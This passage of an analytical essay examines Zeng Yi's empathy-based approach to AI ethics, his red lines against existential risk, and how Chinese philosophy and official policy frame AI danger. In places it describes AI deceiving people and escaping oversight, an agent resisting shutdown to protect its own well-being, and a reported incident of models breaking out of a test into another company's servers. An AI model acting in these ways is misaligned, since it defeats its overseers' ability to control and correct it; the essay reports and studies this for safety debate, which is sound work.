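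Zeng has not changed his mind as AI has improved. At a forum at Renmin University in autumn 2026, he said that AI is still a tool and does not even count as an assistant, because its reasoning does not start from a self, according to Zhao Yutong (2026) in *聪明的AI，会像司马光一样“砸缸”吗？* ("Would a clever AI smash the vat like Sima Guang?"), a report in China Science Daily. By then AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Zeng can reply that this isn't thinking as he defines it, and no theorem an AI proves could refute a definition. But then an AI can become powerful without thinking in his sense. He expects a superintelligence to be conscious, whereas progress so far suggests that AI might surpass people at most intellectual work without any self. Such a system would have none of the empathy that he wants to build on a self, and would be a far more capable version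 of the uncomprehending machine he warned about in 2023.

### From self-perception to moral intuition

Zeng's remedy is a sequence of abilities, which his lecture slides list in order: self-perception, cognitive empathy, distinguishing self from others, emotional empathy, altruism, moral intuition, moral reasoning and moral decisions. Zeng and colleagues model this sequence on evolution, in which mammals' care for their offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and groups.

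His group has worked on several of these steps. *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (Zhao, Lu and Zeng, 2023) models an effect in which people start to feel that a fake hand is their own. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes a model given a form of artificial pain, which was used to motivate rescues.

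The most developed experiment uses a famous Chinese story in which the eleventh-century historian Sima Guang, as a boy, smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, including Zeng, 2025) turns this story into a small grid world. A simulated agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash any vat next to it, and some vats have a person inside. The agent gets no points for sparing vats or saving people. If it walks into a vat itself, it stays stuck until the round ends, and so learns how bad it is to be trapped.

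The team then added two terms to the reward. Both rely on a set of imaginary goals that a computer generates at random, together with the agent's estimates, learned from its own experience, of how well it could pursue each goal from any situation. The damage term penalises an action that leaves the agent's own prospects worse than if it had done nothing. The empathy term applies the same estimates to the other person's situation, and rewards an action that improves that person's prospects. The agent learns to maximise

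total reward = (task reward − α × damage + β × empathy) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)

where α and β set how much each term counts.

| Layout | Measure | Task reward only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person off the agent's route | Rescue rate | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| Rescue needs a detour | Rescue rate | 0.035 | 0.997 |
| Vat on the route, person inside | Rescue rate | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Vat on the route, nobody inside | Vats left intact | 0.038 | 0.992 |
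| C-shaped group of vats, nobody inside | Vats left intact | 0.499 | 0.666 |

In the third row, an agent with no concern for anyone rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in its way. This supports Zeng's complaint that developers cannot judge an AI's values from its behaviour alone. Caution alone was not enough. In the same layout, an agent with the damage term but no empathy term left the vat whole, so it rescued the person in only 0.3% of rounds.

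Tong and colleagues call the agent's motivation intrinsic, but they wrote the empathy term into the reward and chose its weight. They also concede that the grid world is too simple and that their mechanism does not require the agent to understand human morality. So by Zeng's own standard, the agent, like a chatbot, does not know good and evil. *Super Co-alignment* nevertheless cites the experiment, along with another by the group, as an initial demonstration of moral intuition and reasoning.

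The empathy term works because being stuck in a vat is bad for almost any goal, so the agent can guess what a stranger needs without knowing what the stranger wants. The argument from instrumental convergence starts from a similar observation. The damage term is less reassuring. Tong and colleagues adapted it from attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for gaining options as well as for losing them, partly to discourage it from seeking power. They kept only the penalty for losses, which makes no difference in the vat environment but would remove a safeguard in a more capable system.

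Zeng returned to the story at the Renmin forum. He said nobody had taught Sima Guang to break the vat, and that the boy acted from a moral intuition that grew out of experience. He knew that water was dangerous and that a hard object would break a vat, and a child learns from such experiences to put himself in another's place. Zeng said his team wants AI to develop in the same way, through its environment rather than through training data. This is a plausible account of child development, but it differs from Wang's view that innate moral knowing does not come from seeing and hearing, although people use it in everything they see and hear.

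### Whether a self makes AI safer

A robot that can tell its own arm from someone else's has a model of itself, but no obvious reason to care if it is switched off. An experiment from outside Zeng's group indicates that his kind of empathy needs more than a self-model. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) simulated agents that each had to maintain their own well-being, as an animal does. The agents helped a partner when its distress directly affected their own state, but not when they could only observe its condition.

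This is good evidence for Zeng's view that an AI needs emotional as well as cognitive empathy. But the mechanism requires an agent with its own well-being to protect, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who threatens it. If the agent could also rewrite itself, it might find it easier to remove its empathy than to help. Zeng's slides list an AI that evolves to change its own goals among the long-term risks. Zeng and colleagues answer that developers should instil empathy early, while they can still control AI, as parents do with a child, but they offer no evidence that the empathy would last.

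Zeng and his co-authors also grant that skill at reading minds helps an AI deceive people and escape oversight, and they cite research in which language models induced false beliefs in others. They therefore combine empathy with external oversight. Automated tests look for misaligned values and explain them, fixed red lines rule out some actions, and humans make the ultimate decision. They write that an AI's own sense of justice often won't match what people prefer in a moral dilemma. This is a sensible concession, but the plan still depends on people supervising something more intelligent than themselves, which is the problem that moral AI was supposed to ease.

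Under co-alignment, humans and advanced AI would adapt to each other and shape shared values together, so human values would have to change too. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why AGI or superintelligence should keep to conventional human values, and expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. In the same section, they envision a superintelligence that remains "fundamentally human-centric". They don't say who would prevail if the two sides could not agree, or how people could tell whether they had improved their values or been talked out of them by a very persuasive machine. They admit that harmony is not guaranteed, claiming only "good reasons" for it if both sides cooperate, and warn that if either side fails, the whole effort fails.

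Zeng again applied Wang's philosophy to both humans and AI in a comment for the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems or their developers must never do. He wrote that red lines "need unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI". This is an apt use of Wang for governments and companies, since many of them endorse safety principles and then carry on as before. It suits AI less well, because a red line is meant to hold even if the system doesn't understand it.

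### Three models of a virtuous AI

Zeng probably gave the lecture *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* between 28 November 2023, when the rubber-hand paper cited in its slides appeared, and February 2025, by which time the slides were online. One slide sets out possible relationships between people and AI, and seems to attribute the view of AI as a competitor or enemy to "Most Countries in Western Society". The label is odd because Zeng had himself warned the Security Council of extinction. It suggests that, at least in this lecture, he saw the hope of living in harmony with AI as more Asian than the fear of it. His alternative is to model AI on the Confucian *junzi*, the Daoist *zhenren* and the Buddhist awakened one.

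The *junzi*, Confucius's exemplary person, fits Zeng's programme best, because the *junzi* becomes good through long practice among other people and Zeng wants AI to learn empathy from experience.

The Daoist term *zhenren* literally means "true person". According to the *Zhuangzi*, the true people of old did not delight in life or hate death. An AI like that would presumably not resist being switched off, a property that alignment researchers want. But Zeng doesn't mention the passage, and his symbiosis principles give AGI a duty to protect its own existence.

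Zeng's Buddhist model is only a label on a slide, and he does not appear to have developed it in any Chinese-language talk. Buddhist writers draw distinctions that would support his claim that processing information is not understanding. Han Xiao (2020), in *“機器之心”* ("The mind of the machine"), concludes from early Buddhist texts that current AI is not a sentient being, because it feels neither pleasure nor pain and has no compassion. Cheng (2026), in *Reconsidering Intelligence*, distinguishes artificial and human intelligence from *prajñā*, the wisdom that Buddhists seek. Zeng's remedy is harder to reconcile with Buddhism, which teaches that belief in a permanent self feeds craving and suffering. He wants to start by giving the machine a self, but does not explain how it would later awaken from it.

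## What he cites, and how other Chinese thinkers differ

Zeng draws on Confucius and Wang Yangming to describe how AI ought to behave, but on other writers to explain how it could end humanity. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, which he wrote with Guan and colleagues, is his fullest academic account of the danger and cites no Chinese philosopher. The paper cites works from as late as 2024, so Zeng and his colleagues finished it after his first public warnings.

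### The sources of the red-lines paper

The paper's definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom, who ranks risks by scope (how many people and generations a disaster reaches) and severity (how badly it hurts them). Zeng and colleagues split scope into involvement, the share of humanity affected, and persistency, the time it takes to recover, and rename severity "intensity". An existential risk scores the maximum on all three. The extra measure helps distinguish lesser disasters, such as a worldwide blackout that lasts a day and one that lasts a decade, but it makes no difference for extinction, which scores the maximum on either scale. They adopt Bostrom's argument that existential risks matter even when they are improbable, because humanity would lose its whole future.

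They consider only disasters that AI causes directly. They leave out the case of a country that launches nuclear strikes because it envies and fears its rivals' AI, and that of a psychopath who mistakes an AI's neutral analysis for approval of his plan to destroy humanity. This keeps the subject manageable, but it excludes war between AI powers, which may be more likely to cause mass death than an AI that rebels against humans.

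Most of the other authorities they cite are Western too. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, for the warning that dangerous AI could appear at any time, as well as the 2023 extinction statement and the open letter that called for a pause. They also look for scenarios in fiction and tabulate six novels, all written in English, such as Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse*. They leave out Liu Cixin, China's best-known science-fiction writer, although his most famous trilogy is about a threat of human extinction. Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* is on the list but fails their own test of direct causation, because a world war ruined the Earth in that novel.

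Only three of the paper's 30 references are wholly Chinese. Two are Zeng's own: the symbiosis principles and a survey in China whose most common forecast for strong AI was around 2050. The third is a Xinhua report on ethics reviews for scientific research. Three more are international texts with Chinese co-authors, including a statement on red lines from the March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing.

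Zeng and colleagues credit Bostrom and two British AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan, with the argument that a superintelligence might treat people "in the same way humans treat animal species" and drive them to extinction. The idea behind Zeng's comparison of people to ants is therefore one he credits to others, although the comparison looks like the most distinctive part of his warning and the part closest to Buddhist and Daoist respect for other creatures. Zeng adds the moral that people should start treating animals better.

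Footnotes are uncertain evidence of where a belief began, because authors cite what they expect readers to recognise. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, observes that most Chinese essays on AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, while European and North American authors show little interest in Confucianism or Buddhism. A Chinese scientist who had learned his fears from Mencius might still cite Bostrom in an English paper. But Zeng could easily have cited a Chinese source when he made the animal argument, and he had used Chinese sources in English before, in his German talk of 2020.

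### Trust and distrust

The paper also explains how Zeng can both hope for harmony with AI and warn of extinction. Zeng and colleagues distinguish two ways of preparing for advanced AI. Constructive thinking starts from trust and aims for "harmonious symbiosis", which researchers pursue by working out principles for living with AI and teaching it to understand and share human values. Preventive thinking starts from distrust and aims to keep the worst from happening, so people set prohibitions in advance and monitor AI continuously to enforce them.

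They put Zeng's symbiosis principles on the constructive side, along with value alignment and Asimov's laws of robotics. All of these are meant to give an AI good internal motives, and red lines are for when those motives fail. On this account, harmony is a goal and extinction is what might happen if people miss it, so Zeng can argue for harmony and warn of extinction without contradiction.

To find the red lines, they break a catastrophe into three stages. Something triggers a failure, the AI starts to harm people, and the harm spreads until it threatens everyone. People can filter out dangerous triggers, react quickly to the failure, or hinder its spread. They propose four red lines and compare them with the Beijing dialogue's five, which they find "somewhat ad hoc".

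| Area | What AI must not do | Matching red lines from the Beijing dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Bypass or mislead the people supervising it | Deception; power seeking |
| Mass actions | Help anyone target whole populations without their consent, for example through surveillance or manipulation | None |
| Infrastructure | Change the operating rules of systems such as energy, finance or the internet without authorisation | Cyberattacks |
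| Research | Pursue its own research on technologies that endanger people or do not clearly benefit them | Autonomous replication or improvement; help with weapons |

The ban on mass actions is the group's own addition, and it comes closest to what Zeng told the Security Council about AI that exploits human weaknesses. The ban on research is the weakest of the four. The group derives the other three from the stages of a catastrophe but not this one, so it is as ad hoc as the list the group criticises. The group also suggests that such research could proceed under supervision if it is crucial for further AI development, the field where an exception would be most dangerous.

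None of the four red lines needs Confucius. The authors recommend nuclear safety and biosafety as models for enforcing them.

Trust and distrust may also be harder to combine than the paper suggests. Zeng thinks a superintelligence will learn from how humans behave. If so, it will also learn from being watched, restricted and presumed dangerous, and it might conclude that different kinds of mind treat each other with distrust. Parents love their children and restrict them too, but they lift the restrictions as the children grow up. Zeng and colleagues do not say when, if ever, a well-behaved AI would be released from the red lines.

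### The order of events

Zeng published his first harmony principles five years before he signed the extinction statement in 2023, so he did not add harmony then to make a borrowed warning look Chinese. But the dates do not show that harmony led him to the warning. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and by 2018 Zeng was already cataloguing Western principles such as Asilomar's, so he had met both traditions by the time he published on either.

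Zeng most likely got the claim that superintelligence could end humanity from Western writers, since he defines the risk in Bostrom's terms and credits Westerners with the comparison to animals. His near-term warning comes more from his own view that machines process information without understanding it, and from the example of Chinese delivery riders, which he described in 2020.

It is harder to trace why extinction matters to Zeng, because nobody needs a philosophy to object to it. He also cares about other forms of life, so he sees more at stake than Bostrom's definition covers. In his remedy, the red lines come from international safety work, while the idea of harmony, he says, has Confucian roots. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about where his warning comes from, one pointing to the remedy as Chinese and the other to the definition as Western.

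### Calm and alarm from the same classics

Song Bing, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, writes in Noema that many Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. This suggests that Chinese philosophy does not naturally lead to fear of AI. She gives three reasons for the difference.

1. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put humans at the top of the universe. People have always lived alongside beings that surpass them in some respects, and in Daoism, which is full of immortals, a digital being could be one more.
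2. The *Book of Changes*, a classic that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, treats constant change as the normal state of things. Song quotes its German translator Richard Wilhelm: "There is no situation without a way out."
3. All three traditions ask people to examine and improve themselves first. Humans may be the real problem, and they will not build moral AI unless they become more moral.

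The first reason can support either calm or alarm. If humans hold no special rank, being surpassed by AI is no great loss. But a Buddhist who values all sentient beings equally would still see human extinction as eight billion deaths. Song also notes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for nature can be a reason to guide or even suppress it, as she says many Chinese philosophers advocate.

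Extinction also fits poorly with the *Book of Changes*. Wilhelm argues that people can plant the seed of a new situation even in the worst times, which requires that some people survive.

The third reason is nearly the same as what Zeng told the Security Council about changing human conduct. Song uses it to explain calm, while Zeng includes it in a warning. Tang Shiqi (2026), who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, also makes it a warning in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the questions of our time about AI"). He calls AI a mirror of human intelligence and argues that the control, deceit, hatred and war in human relations are bound to appear in its thinking. He expects people's relations with AI to be complicated and dangerous until they treat one another humanely. The only thinker he invokes is Marx, so a Chinese scholar can reach this conclusion without citing the classics.

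Song mentions in passing that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machines will surpass human intelligence. This may matter more than any of her three other explanations, because someone who doubts that machines will surpass us has no reason to fear superintelligence, whatever he thinks about heaven and earth. The doubt has become harder to sustain. Tang already grants that AI reasons more rigorously than the best human brain, though he thinks it lacks intuition and moral feeling. The same philosophers do worry about more immediate problems, such as the loss of free will. Song finds that Confucians are the most alarmed, because robots that care for old people threaten the family duties central to Confucian ethics.

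Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, does take superintelligence seriously. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, summarises a 2018 essay in which Zhao separates near-term dangers from the existential risk of superintelligence. The near-term dangers are a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, the alienation of people from one another, and AI weapons. For superintelligence he sets three conditions of safety:

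- boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and machines need not compete for resources;
- a kind of bomb inside every AI system that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming;
- a new world politics based on *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", an ancient Chinese idea that Zhao has developed into a theory of a world order with no outsiders.

The first condition only partly answers the scarce-resources part of the instrumental convergence argument, since a machine with unlimited energy might still seek land, minerals or freedom from interference. The bomb is hard to reconcile with Zeng's hope that AI will evolve towards greater empathy, since Zhao would destroy an AI for trying to change itself. *Tianxia* would help with rivalry between states, which could tempt them to skip the other two precautions.

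Zhao's fear of a contest over resources is close to Bostrom's, but his political remedy is plainly Chinese. Zeng's thinking divides in a similar way. Song accepts much of Zeng's remedy without sharing his alarm. According to Di Toro, she proposes harmony and compassion as basic values for AI ethics and would extend them to conscious machines if any appear. The traditions therefore seem to support neither alarm nor calm. The alarmed and calm thinkers differ mainly in how powerful they expect machines to become, and the classics contain no prediction about that.

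### Harmony as an official word

Zeng may also talk about harmony because his government does. Di Toro traces the modern slogan to 2004, when President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society". In June 2019 a national expert committee published eight principles for AI and put harmony first. In DigiChina's translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), the principles call on developers to "promote human-machine harmony" and to help build "a community of common destiny for humanity", the government slogan that Zeng echoed at the Security Council.

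Zeng belongs to that committee, so he may have helped put the word there. The eighth principle also shows a small sign of his influence. In the English version on a Chinese Academy of Sciences website, it calls for "continuous research and foresight" about the risks of more advanced AI. Three weeks earlier, Zeng's Beijing principles had called for continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. But the committee signed the document collectively, so the text doesn't show who wrote which line.

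Even his classical quotations overlap with official language. *Hezhong gongji*, the river-crossing phrase from his German talk, is also common in Chinese political speeches. President Xi Jinping used it in July 2026 as the heading for one of his four points on AI governance.

None of this shows that Zeng is insincere. People can believe a slogan, and a Chinese scientist and a Chinese official may have learned the same phrases at school. He also uses the word to support ideas that the slogan doesn't require, such as giving machines a right to privacy and warning people against prejudice towards them. Neither idea appears in the 2019 principles, which say AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values, or in the committee's 2021 ethical norms, which hold humans ultimately responsible.

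Appeals to "harmony" in Party magazines can rest on a very different view of AI from Zeng's. In June 2026 the editors of *Hongqi Wengao* introduced a set of essays that they hoped would promote "harmonious coexistence" between humans and machines. In the first essay, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What we need more as AI grows stronger"), Yang Jianlei (2026) insists that AI is a tool of production, not "digital life", and regards panic about machines replacing people as a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes. Zeng agrees that today's AI is a tool, but he expects superintelligence to be alive and thinks the panic has a basis. If Zeng only wanted official approval, Yang's version of harmony would have been safer to adopt. So although the official slogan may well explain why Zeng chose the word, it doesn't explain how he uses it.

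### How typical he is

By 2024, Chinese regulators had started to write about losing control of AI. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a safety framework from September 2024. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A year later, the internet regulator added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website connected loss of control to human survival. In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Two weeks earlier, according to Guancha, Zeng had told the World Peace Forum that people must never forget their responsibility to control it.

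Official priorities still differ from his. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he gave priority to threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, and did not mention extinction. The same month, according to a headline in The Straits Times, Global Times attacked calls by the American company Anthropic to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Global Times had printed Zeng's defence of the pause letter in 2023. It may be more willing to accept calls for a slowdown from a Beijing scientist than from an American company, or it may have changed its line as the competition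 grew fiercer.

Later official writing moved closer to Zeng. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports a new safety framework with a warning that AI development may start to accelerate itself. Then, on 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), signed Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

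An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take the article's term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The words about goals and survival are clear on either reading. He also reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's opinion and not a change of policy. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage word for word on 27 November, so the editors apparently stood by it.

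Party writers also draw on Western sources to describe the danger. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), a July commentary on the same website, discusses an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He explains it with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth to do so. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's reply that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. He takes his remedy from Xi's four points. Zeng is therefore not alone in combining a Western account of the danger with a Chinese remedy.

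Zeng's proposals for dealing with the threat to human survival remain unusual. Qing Yuan mentions the threat in one sentence of a long article that also covers attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. He wants firm red lines and human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and he proposes that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief. He does not mention duties towards AI, and he does not call for a slowdown, which Zeng had recommended in People's Daily ten months earlier.
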